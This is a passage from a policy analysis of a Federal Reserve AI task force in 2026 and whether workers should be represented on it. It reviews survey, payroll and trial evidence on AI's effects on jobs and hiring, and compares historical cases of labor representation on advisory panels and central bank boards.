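Andreessen and Jones agree that a few slow parts of the economy will hold back the rest, but disagree about why. If a state abolished most of its rules on who may provide nursing care, Andreessen would expect AI to spread and prices to fall. Jones and Tonetti would expect less to change, because they list helping a patient with dementia through a confused night among the tasks that people will probably do for decades. The disagreement matters to the Fed because it affects how soon AI might lower inflation and whether Congress could speed that up.

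They disagree most sharply about safety. Jones argues that avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying from AI would be worth about $100,000 to each American, if Americans value avoiding this risk as they do other risks of death. He thinks spending $100 billion a year on safety is easy to justify, and has asked whether the government should tax AI chips to pay for it. Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that people would die if AI were slowed, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He seems very unlikely to support the tax.

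Jones works for an AI company and wants far more spending to address AI's dangers, while Andreessen invests in AI companies and thinks slowing them down would cause deaths. The senators were therefore wrong to infer that people with ties to the same industry can't really disagree. But their disagreement is mostly about growth and catastrophe, and only slightly about employment.

### The other four task forces

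Warsh did choose people with clearly different views for some of his other panels. The task force on inflation includes three economists from different traditions. Thomas Sargent is known for arguing that inflation can fall quickly and with little economic harm if people believe the government is committed to reducing it. Greg Mankiw has emphasized that companies are slow to change their prices, which is one reason lowering inflation usually raises unemployment. Workers have a large stake in which of these two is right. William White warned before the 2008 financial crisis that low interest rates could feed dangerous borrowing even while inflation was low.

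Members of the balance sheet group also disagree. Jeremy Stein has argued that a large Fed balance sheet can make the financial system safer because it gives investors a safe place to keep money for short periods. Raghuram Rajan has warned that banks come to depend on the money the Fed creates when it buys bonds, which makes the purchases hard to stop.

The communications group looks more uniform, since Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King have all worked in central banks, though in three different countries. The American Conservative's *Marc Andreessen Among Appointees to New Federal Reserve Task Forces* points to the political range across the panels, since Mankiw and Fisher served under George W. Bush and Karen Dynan served under Barack Obama. But party is a poor guide to people's views on technical questions, and an economist from each party might well agree about AI.

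The data group is the most awkward comparison for Warsh because its leaders have much of the experience that Senator Smith wanted on the AI panel, although the Federal Reserve announced that the group's task was to improve economic data. Kevin Murphy coauthored a well-known 1992 study of how supply and demand for educated workers changed their wages relative to those of other workers. Raj Chetty studies whether children grow up to earn more than their parents. Doug McMillon ran Walmart, the country's largest private employer, and said in 2025 that AI would change every job there. None of them represents workers, but any of them could have asked Andreessen harder questions about what happened to the bookkeepers.

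### Views missing from the panel

Some economists expect AI to add very little to growth. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Cowen is more hopeful. He expects human bottlenecks to keep growth to about 2.5 percent a year, according to a summary of his June 2026 talk in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (New Savanna, 2026).

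Jones partly represents this group, since growth in his slow simulation also reaches about 2.5 percent, but much later. Nobody on the panel has argued that the AI boom itself is a mistake. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Servaas Storm writes that the AI bubble "is about to pop". People who predict the end of a boom are usually early, but the Fed's own staff included a disappointing AI boom among their three scenarios, and none of the task force's leaders thinks it likely.

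Some of this skepticism may come from the FOMC itself. In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, Pethokoukis (2026) contrasts optimists in San Francisco with skeptical economists on the East Coast, and counts the Fed among the skeptics' institutions.

Other people expect AI to eliminate many jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May 2025 that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Jones, who works for Anthropic, has not publicly adopted this forecast, although he and Korinek included heavy job losses in their extreme scenario. Saphir and Schneider report that Barr and Cook at the Fed share some of the worry about jobs.

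A third view missing from the panel is that AI could hurt workers without putting many of them out of work. When a tool makes an employee more productive, her pay rises only if other employers compete to hire her or she can bargain for a share of the gain. If the same tool makes her easier to replace, her employer may be able to hold down her pay without laying anyone off, so the unemployment rate would not change.

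Briefly's 2026 news analysis *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* similarly argues that labor's share of income has fallen markedly since the 1980s and that AI may reduce it further. In his speech *Innovation At The Speed Of AI*, Waller (2025) welcomed disruption for its benefits but also said that new technology changes power relationships "in unsettling ways". The weak links model can't settle whether this will happen, because Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, in which no employer has the power to hold down wages. Jones mentions market power as a possible cause of the decline in labor's share but doesn't study it.

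The panel also offers little guidance on what governments should do for workers in the meantime. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favor targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The FOMC's unemployment forecasts would depend on whether Congress adopted any of these policies.

Jones and Andreessen could still have one argument that matters a great deal to workers. Andreessen has called stories of AI job loss fake, whereas Jones expects pay to fall in jobs that AI can do entirely. If Jones pressed the point, the task force would have to estimate how many jobs AI can do entirely, like driving for Uber, and how many it can do only in part, like radiology. Even then, none of its leaders has studied how long displaced people go without work, what they earn afterwards, or how much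 of the gain from AI their employers keep. Warsh could have asked Murphy and Chetty for help with wages and incomes, since they were already advising the Fed on data.

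## What workers' own accounts add to the evidence

None of the task force's leaders has studied how displaced people fare, and the senators think workers could supply some of the missing knowledge. In the letter from the Office of Senator Warnock, they write that workers have "the necessary first-hand accounting" of how AI is changing daily tasks and are "best positioned to describe how that impact is unfolding". Workers know their own tasks, but the senators are also concerned with AI's effect on the labor force as a whole, and a person can know her own job well without knowing much about other people's.

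### What a worker can and can't observe

A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, would know that software now drafts the letters she used to write and that she spends her mornings checking them. She would also know that her daily quota has risen from 25 claims to 40, that her manager gets an hourly report on her output, and that the company hasn't replaced two colleagues who left.

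She doesn't know why the company hasn't filled the two jobs. It may need fewer people because of the software, but it may also have lost customers or be cutting costs because interest rates are high. She also can't tell whether the people who would have filled those jobs found work elsewhere.

Managers don't know everything either. In November 2026, three Anthropic economists reported on 66 interviews with people at 58 US companies, from dental practices and trucking firms to investment funds. One manager complained that employees who saved ten hours a week with AI spent the time walking their dogs, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026; Hungarian for, roughly, "they aren't firing, they just aren't hiring"). Some in-house experts were reluctant to help build systems that would replace them. One department head made employees uneasy by checking every morning how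 much each person had done per hour.

All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, and the economists did not select them at random, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. But they suggest that the Fed would miss something by asking only managers. An employee who hides from her boss how much time AI saves her has much less reason to hide it in an anonymous survey, though she might still keep quiet as a named member of a Fed task force.

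Official job descriptions can also be wrong in ways that workers would notice. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Fed's Board, used a Labor Department database to identify occupations that involve a lot of programming. The database has no programming score for software developers, and its list of their tasks suggests that they mostly design products and meet clients. The economists estimated a low score from that list but overrode it, partly because of what developers had reported about their duties. Otherwise they might have left out an occupation with more than 1 percent of US employment.

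TechEquity, an advocacy group, reviewed 28 widely cited publications on AI and jobs. It argues in *AI & Jobs* that researchers often treat AI companies' data as sufficient when they also need data from workers and from the companies that adopt AI. The group has its own agenda, but it is right about the limits of AI companies' data. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said in the San Francisco Fed's *The Economic Value of AI at Work and at Home* (2026) that about 30 percent of the ChatGPT use he had studied was for work, and that the study left out business accounts. An AI company that sees someone ask for help with a spreadsheet usually can't see whether she then took over a colleague's work or went home early.

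### Why surveys of workers find more AI use

Surveys of workers have usually found much more AI use than surveys of companies. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, a Fed staff note by Crane, Green and Soto (2025), reported that between 20 and 40 percent of workers used AI at work, while estimates for companies ranged from 5 to about 40 percent. The gap was widest between worker surveys and the main US survey of companies, which for a long time put adoption at only 5 to 7 percent.

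Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the gap is mostly a result of how the surveys measure AI use. This weakens the gap as evidence for the senators, who could otherwise cite it as a sign that employees were using AI without their employers noticing. A newer Fed staff note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025.

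| Who answered | What the survey estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses of all sizes (Census Bureau) | Share of companies that use AI | 18% |
| Individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Senior executives (Atlanta Fed) | Share of workers whose company uses AI | 78% |

All three results could be right. A town might have 100 companies, one with 500 employees and 99 with five each. If the large company and 17 of the small ones use AI, 18 percent of the companies use it, but those companies employ 585 of the town's 995 workers, or 59 percent. If seven in ten of those 585 people use AI themselves, a survey of all the town's workers will find that 41 percent do.

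US employment is similarly concentrated. According to Allen, companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all companies but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

The wording of survey questions also affects how much AI use companies report. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked companies whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used it only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. The bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and reported use in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points.

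Some employees use AI without telling their employers. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap, because executives themselves now report so much use. About one in ten companies in the Census survey said they did not know whether they used AI, too few to account for the gap.

Workers and executives disagree more about what AI will do. Allen cites research in which senior executives expected larger productivity gains and lower employment than workers did. If the task force relied on executives, it might overestimate both the benefits of AI and the job losses.

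The newest figures are almost the same. At the San Francisco Fed's June 2026 event, the host put use at about 20 percent of companies and 40 percent of people aged 18 to 64. Much of this use is light. Allen reports that only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, and the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls its use at work "widespread but shallow". The number of people who have used a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs are at risk. To estimate that, the Fed would need to know what people use it for and what they have stopped doing.

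### What workers reported in 2026

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, asked 1,250 US workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6 percent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 percent believed AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey between 30 July and 4 August 2026, and the college funded it. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist and runs a consultancy on responsible AI, found the results surprising.

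Three percent of the US labor force is about 5 million people. Goldman Sachs attributed 208,000 US corporate layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). The estimate based on Dixon's survey is about 25 times as large.

Goldman's count is probably too low, because many employers never announce or explain layoffs. Dixon's 3 percent is probably too high, because workers may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, as Andreessen accuses companies of doing. Dixon's figure also represents fewer than 40 people. If one respondent in a hundred misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong answer, those errors could account for a third of that 3 percent.

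Workers worry about AI much more than their own experience of job loss would suggest. People Matters reports that in a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, 16 percent of workers were very or extremely worried about losing their jobs to AI within a year, and another 40 percent had some concern. In a Quinnipiac University poll that TechEquity cites, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent about a year earlier.

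These fears are poor evidence about how many jobs AI will eliminate, but the Fed still has a reason to track them. People who fear losing their jobs tend to spend less and may accept smaller raises, which affects prices and employment whether or not their fears come true.

The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, also published a poll on AI in June 2026. According to the Semafor journalist Mueller, it found that workers trusted unions more than anyone else to protect them from AI's harms. Mueller's interview with the federation's president doesn't give the sample size, and the federation has an obvious interest in the result. Even if the result is accurate, it shows whom workers trust, not how AI is affecting their jobs, so it supports Senator Smith's concern about the task force's credibility better than it supports the claim about first-hand knowledge.

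### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Workers can also be wrong about their own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. If the developers had decided for themselves, they might have saved AI for the hardest tasks, which would have made it look slow.

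METR (2026) reports that the developers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. A task that would normally take 100 minutes would have taken them about 120, and they would have thought it took 80. Clawdbytes (2026) describes this as overestimating AI's effect by roughly 40 percentage points.

This mistake is easy to make. A developer does each task only once, so she can't compare how long it takes with and without AI, and work can feel faster when it takes less effort. Outside economists and machine learning researchers did even worse, predicting that AI would reduce the time needed by almost 40 percent. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust anyone's impressions of productivity, including those of investors and executives.

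METR's later results suggest that AI has become more useful to developers, but they don't establish by how much. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the original trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI. The gain for 47 new participants was only 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI stayed away, the experiment understated its benefit.

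METR thinks developers were probably getting a bigger speedup by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". Birchtree quotes the passage in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

In May 2026, METR published a survey of about 350 technical workers. They estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable as of March, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain. METR could check the public work of two of them, and both seemed to have greatly exaggerated, according to Clawdbytes.

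These are all errors in estimating amounts. A developer who doesn't know whether AI saved her 20 minutes can still report that she now reviews code instead of writing it, or that she would refuse to work without the tool. The Fed could trust workers' descriptions of what has changed more than their estimates of how much faster they work.

### People who were never hired

A survey of employed people can't reach those who would have been hired if companies had not started using AI. Suppose a company with 100 employees normally hires ten graduates a year, but hires only five this year because it uses AI for some of the work. All 100 employees can truthfully say that nobody lost a job. The five graduates who missed out know only that they didn't get an offer. If they later work in a café and somebody asks them Dixon's question, they will answer no, because they were never employed in the jobs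 that AI replaced.

In Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies, reduced hiring was far more common than layoffs. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI, while only two had eliminated a job completely and let someone go because of automation. Nine had cut back on contractors, and one financial company had dropped well over 100 data processors and developers abroad. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce it or provide technical support.

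Unemployment insurance records have a similar gap, because recent graduates often haven't worked enough to claim benefits. A union official on the task force might not hear from these graduates either, since they may not have joined a union. But current employees can help a little. The claims handler knows her company left two jobs unfilled, so a survey could ask her about vacancies as well as layoffs. The Fed needs payroll records to count the missing hires across the economy.

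### What payroll and linked records show

The most influential US study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many tasks AI could plausibly do or speed up, then compared employment in the most exposed two-fifths with employment in the rest.

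Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 11 percent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the less exposed occupations, it rose by 10 percent. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the less exposed group. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

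Almost all of the difference came from hiring. Young people in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their work. Base pay changed little, though the records exclude bonuses and company shares.

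Brynjolfsson and his coauthors do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. When they account for how many people in each occupation have a college degree, the estimated shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

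The ADP sample also overrepresents large companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a national Census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. The 19 percent figure is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, that no single study can settle the matter.

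In an October 2026 rebuttal, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues argue that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began to rise too early for AI to be the cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk in each occupation. In the more exposed occupations, it began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then leveled off. The change closely followed the Fed's interest rate. Once the researchers accounted for that, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

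Because these records miss many graduates, Frank and his coauthors also studied about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Students who graduated from 2021 onward entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates, and again the change began before ChatGPT's release. Frank is also affiliated with a Microsoft research institute, so a task force that wanted evidence free of industry ties would have to treat this study with some care too.

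The rebuttal is strong evidence against dating AI's effect on jobs from the release of ChatGPT, but a weaker explanation of what has happened since. The unemployment records end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn job data in December 2024. The gap in the payroll data kept growing through June 2026, after interest rates had fallen from their peak. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also found that adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates left their estimate almost unchanged, although they acknowledge that their measure may suit factories and construction better than office work.

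Crane and Soto, the Fed economists, asked whether programmers were struggling only because their industries were. They calculated how many programmers there would be if programmers' share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant while the industry grew or shrank. After adjusting for these industry changes, they found that annual growth in programming jobs had been about 3 percentage points lower since ChatGPT came out. The number of programmers was still growing, but more slowly.

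Goldman Sachs found that US industries that use more AI had weaker employment, but the Financial Times columnist Burn-Murdoch reports that the link disappears in more comprehensive employment data (*هل بدأت أدلة تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي على سوق العمل في الظهور؟*, November 2026, in Arabic translation). Entry-level software jobs have declined in several countries, but most of the pattern fades outside the technology industry and outside the United States.

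The best evidence on what happens to people who use AI, as opposed to people in jobs where they could, comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, to government records of each person's pay and hours. It estimates the effect of chatbots by comparing the change in users' earnings since before ChatGPT with the change for similar non-users.

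The study found no average effect and ruled out one larger than 2 percent in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but not more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. That counts against AI as the cause, though a company could also hold off hiring because it expects to use AI later.

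The survey answers showed changes that did not appear in the government records. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained workers to use them, 93 percent had tried them and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Most users spent the time they saved on other work. Humlum warns in RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the research, that anyone who looks only at employment and wages will miss this transformation.

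The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so the results may be out of date. The method is still the best model for the Fed, because Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers for information only they could provide and used official records for the rest.

### Was Warsh right that AI hasn't displaced workers?

Warsh told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that recent data showed AI "hasn't displaced workers at this point" and seemed to have made them a bit more productive. FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026) reports that he thought it was too early to know whether this would last, and that the Fed was very focused on what the economy would look like in 12 to 18 months.

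The statement is literally wrong, because some people have lost their jobs to AI, but it was a reasonable description of the whole economy then and still was in early December. In the ADP data, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent for all occupations. People Matters reports that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had recently fallen to their lowest level of 2026, although companies announced more job cuts in November.

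But displacement was the wrong thing to look for, because companies may respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. A 23-year-old could then find it much harder to start a career even though almost no workers are displaced. The first version of the ADP study had already drawn attention to young workers in August 2025, and Crane and Soto, who work for the Fed, had published their results on programmers four months before the hearing.

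AI has probably caused some of the decline in hiring, especially since 2025, because the gap has kept growing and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Nobody has established how much of the decline is due to AI. Warsh has become more cautious. Rugaber reported that he spent more time on AI's risks at the November conference than in earlier speeches, and IANS reported that he said productivity had not yet shown a definitive, lasting improvement.

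### Which questions need workers' answers

| Question | Best evidence | Who could best supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks has AI taken over or added? | Workers' descriptions | A large, regular survey |
| Has AI increased the pace of work or monitoring? | Workers' descriptions, plus employers' records | A survey, with interviews to explain the answers |
| Are employees hiding the time they save? | Confidential answers | An anonymous survey |
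| How much faster does AI make people? | Randomized trials | Economists |
| How many people has AI displaced or kept from being hired? | Payroll and benefit records over several years | A labor economist |
| What happens to people after they lose a job? | Pay records linked to surveys | A labor economist, with a survey |
| Which of these questions should the Fed study first? | Judgment about what matters | The task force's members, including a worker representative |

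The senators are right that the Fed needs to hear from workers, but most items in the table require hearing from thousands of them. A warehouse worker on the task force could describe her own warehouse, and a union official could describe many more workplaces, though mostly unionized ones. To judge maximum employment, the FOMC needs to know whether unemployment has risen because of weak demand or because displaced workers lack the skills for other jobs. Neither the worker nor the official could tell it that, and a labor economist with good data would have a better chance of doing so.

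A worker representative would be most useful when the task force is deciding what to ask. When the Census Bureau changed a few words in its question, the number of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled. Similarly, a survey that asks only about layoffs will miss most of what Anthropic's economists heard from employers. Good survey designers test their questions on workers, which doesn't require a worker on the task force. But they test only the questions they have been asked to write, so someone on the task force must first want to know about unfilled jobs, hourly monitoring or what happened to the contractors.

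## Ways to represent workers, and what the Fed did

Adding worker representatives to the task force is one way to bring workers into its study of AI. Warsh could also ask unions to comment on a draft, invite workers to testify, or pay for a large survey. The senators wanted seats on the task force, while Warsh had told Smith in July that it would hear from affected people, which is closer to testimony.

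### Seats, consultation, testimony and surveys

| Form | What workers get | What it costs the body |
|---|---|---|
| A seat | A say in the questions, the draft and the findings, and the chance to dissent | Slower agreement, and perhaps bargaining over the findings |
| Formal consultation | A look at the draft and a chance to object before it is final | Several weeks, and the work of answering objections |
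| Invited testimony | A few minutes to describe what they have seen | Very little |
| Systematic data collection | Results based on thousands of people, most of whom belong to no union | Money, staff time and months of preparation |

A union official with a seat couldn't outvote Andreessen, Jones and Sharma, but she could write a dissent if they ignored what happened to people after a layoff. The FOMC would then know that the leaders had disagreed. However, her union would find it hard to criticize a report she had signed. She might also bargain over the findings, accepting a forecast she didn't believe to get a paragraph about training.

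Consultation works best when the group seeking comments has to answer them. Federal agencies that write regulations generally have to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the important ones. If they don't, a court can strike down the rule. The task force has no such duty, so Warsh would have to impose one. He could send the draft report to the AFL-CIO and to groups that speak for nonunion workers, give them three weeks to respond, and publish their objections with the final report.

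A survey needs far more people than a hearing does. Suppose 3 percent of a random sample of 1,250 workers say they lost a job to AI, as in Jeffrey Dixon's poll. Given sampling error alone, the national figure could be between about 3.5 and 6.7 million people. With 10,000 respondents, the range would narrow to about 4.5 to 5.7 million. Neither sample would correct for people who are wrong about why they lost their jobs.

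Government surveys already collect some of this information. The New York Fed asks a panel of households every month how likely they think they are to lose their jobs. Every two years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks displaced workers whether their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. Adding a question about software would be cheap, but the bureau's next round is not due until January 2028. For a report due at the end of 2026, the task force would have to commission a quick survey or rely on existing data.

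### Labor directors at the Reserve Banks

US law already gives labor a small place in the Fed. Each of the twelve Reserve Banks has nine directors. Three represent its member commercial banks, and the other six are supposed to represent the public. In 1976, a House Banking Committee study found that bankers and executives of large companies dominated the twelve boards, which included no women.

The following year, Congress changed the law to require those who choose each Reserve Bank's six public directors to give "due but not exclusive consideration" to the interests of agriculture, commerce, industry, services, labor and consumers. If the six interests had equal shares of the 72 public seats, labor would have 12. Union officials have usually held only a few. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that labor and consumer groups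 were less represented than other sectors.

One of those few, Denis Hughes, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, took over as chair of the New York Fed's directors in 2009. He had been the deputy chair, and the previous chair had resigned after criticism of his shares in Goldman Sachs, a bank the Fed had begun to supervise.

Reserve Bank directors propose the rate at which their bank lends to commercial banks, though the Board of Governors can reject it. They don't vote on the federal funds rate. Since 2010, only the six directors who represent the public have chosen the bank's president. A union official can therefore be one of six people who pick a member of the FOMC, which is more influence than a seat on the task force would bring. But the boards don't publish how each director voted, so outsiders can't tell whether a labor director has ever changed the outcome.

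The 1977 law also shows the risk of loose wording. It requires consideration of labor but does not require a labor director, so a board that considers a union official and then picks another executive has complied. The senators' phrase "represent the perspective of workers" has the same weakness, because Warsh could appoint a human resources executive and argue that he had done what they asked.

### How the Fed has listened to the public

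Bankers have had a formal way to advise the Fed since Congress created it in 1913. The Federal Advisory Council has one member from each of the twelve Fed districts, by custom a banker, and meets with the Board of Governors at least four times a year. No law gives unions a similar council.

Community groups have had less secure arrangements. Congress created a Consumer Advisory Council in 1976, but it ended in 2011 after the Fed lost most of its consumer protection duties. In 2015, the Board set up a Community Advisory Council of about 15 people, focused on low- and moderate-income households. No statute required that council, so the Board could close it.

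Much of the Fed's contact with workers is informal. In a 2024 TIME interview, *S.F. Federal Reserve Bank President on AI, the Labor Market*, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly said she works with community groups, government officials and "worker groups" and uses what she learns in her monetary policy decisions. Saphir and Schneider report that Cook spoke at a forum in Oakland in September 2026, where the city's mayor, Barbara Lee, warned against letting AI become a tool for displacement. Such meetings are useful, but what the Fed learns from them depends on which officials attend and what they remember.

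The Fed's most ambitious attempt was Fed Listens, a series of more than a dozen public events in 2019, held as part of a review of its monetary policy strategy. The speakers included people from community colleges, job training programs and unions. At the main conference in Chicago, Patrick Dujakovich, president of the Greater Kansas City AFL-CIO and a director of the Kansas City Fed, sat on a panel about what full employment looked like in people's communities.

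The FOMC then changed its strategy in August 2020. It had previously said it would try to reduce "deviations" of employment from its maximum level, which could mean raising interest rates when unemployment looked too low. It replaced that word with "shortfalls", so low unemployment would no longer be a sufficient reason to raise rates. Participants in Fed Listens had described the benefits of a strong labor market, particularly for low- and moderate-income communities, and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said the change reflected those benefits.

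This is the best American example of workers' accounts influencing monetary policy, and it did not involve giving workers a seat. It is hard to tell how much the stories from Fed Listens mattered, though, because they agreed with the data. Low inflation in the 2010s had already convinced many economists that the Fed had been too quick to raise rates. Critics later argued that the new strategy made the Fed slow to respond to inflation in 2021. The FOMC dropped the word "shortfalls" in August 2025, after another review that also included Fed Listens events.

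### The automation commission of 1964–66

The closest precedent for what the senators want is the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress created in 1964 because many people feared computers and automatic machinery would cause mass unemployment. President Johnson appointed 14 members, three of whom led or had led unions: Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers, Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers and Albert Hayes of the Machinists.

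They served alongside the kind of people Warsh chose in 2026. Thomas Watson Jr. ran IBM, the leading computer company, and Patrick Haggerty ran Texas Instruments, which made electronic components. Robert Solow was an economist known for his theory of growth. The commission also included the sociologist Daniel Bell and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Howard Bowen, a university president and economist, chaired it.

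The commission reported in early 1966 that high unemployment since the mid-1950s was due mainly to weak demand rather than automation. Output per hour had grown by about 3 percent a year since the Second World War, up from about 2 percent in earlier decades, but the commission thought the economy could absorb this if total spending grew fast enough. Unemployment had fallen from more than 5 percent in 1964 to about 4 percent by the time the report came out, after a large tax cut and the start of heavy spending on the Vietnam War.

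The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but it did not treat the loss of particular jobs as harmless. It proposed that the government guarantee a minimum income and employ people who could not find work, starting with about 500,000 jobs. It also wanted each Reserve Bank to lead economic development in its region, with an advisory council drawn from the main interest groups there. Congress did not adopt the larger proposals at the time.

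Reuther had warned about automation for a decade, yet he signed a report that rejected the most alarming version of that warning. This counts against the fear that a union leader on a panel will refuse to accept evidence. The union members still showed independence from the rest of the panel by adding a comment that the report lacked urgency.

It's much harder to say what the three union leaders changed. Unions favored public jobs, but so did Young and several of the academics, and the commission might have proposed public jobs anyway. The commission had more than a year to work, compared with less than six months for the Fed's task force. With 14 members, it could include three union leaders without giving them control. If the senators got two worker representatives on a panel of five, workers would have a much larger share of the seats.

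### Union members at other central banks

The National Bank of Belgium's Council of Regency has two seats reserved for people proposed by the main unions. The council discusses the economy and approves the bank's budget and accounts. It also includes members from business and agriculture and a group proposed by the finance minister.

The regents have no vote on interest rates. Belgium uses the euro, so the European Central Bank's Governing Council sets its rates, and the Belgian governor sits on that council as an individual. EU treaties forbid the governor to take instructions from anyone, including the regents. Belgium's unions are guaranteed a voice inside the central bank, but mainly on matters other than monetary policy.

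Australia has gone further by including serving union leaders in decisions on monetary policy. Bob Hawke, later prime minister, sat on the Reserve Bank of Australia's board from 1973 to 1980 while he was president of the Australian Council of Trade Unions. Bill Kelty, the council's secretary, was a member from 1987 to 1996.

Having Kelty, a union leader, on the board did not spare Australian workers from high interest rates and unemployment. The cash rate, Australia's equivalent of the federal funds rate, reached about 18 percent in late 1989. A recession followed, and unemployment rose to about 11 percent in 1992. Kelty may have made this less severe in ways the public can't see. He could also tell his colleagues what wage increases unions were likely to seek, which is very useful for forecasting inflation.

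Iain Ross, a former union official who later ran Australia's industrial relations tribunal, joined the board of the Reserve Bank of Australia in 2023. He has experience as a labor advocate but doesn't answer to union members. Since 2025, the bank has published the number of votes on each side of a rate decision, such as six to three in July 2025, but not the names, so outsiders can't tell whether he votes differently from the economists and business executives on the board.

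None of these cases shows that a union member's seat changed a decision. This is partly because central banks keep individual votes and discussions private, and nobody knows what the same body would have decided without that member. Company boards allow a better comparison. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended a requirement for some new German companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Older companies had to keep those seats.

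The economists compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages or labor's share of income, and the companies that kept them invested somewhat more, if anything. This suggests that minority seats don't transfer much money to workers or do the damage that opponents expect. But a company board can outvote its worker members on a wage increase, while an advisory panel may be easier to influence because its members have less to lose by adding a question to a study.

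### The speakers in San Francisco

The San Francisco conference on 16 November was the best public test of Warsh's alternative to giving workers a seat on the task force. The San Francisco Fed said it expected the event to give the task force "input from a wide range of stakeholders" on the economy and the labor market. It listed 13 panelists and participants, besides Warsh and Daly, who moderated.

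| Role | Speakers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company chief executives | Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks), Patrick Collison (Stripe), Max Levchin (Affirm), Jim Liefer (Ambi Robotics) | 4 |
| Technology investor | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | 1 |
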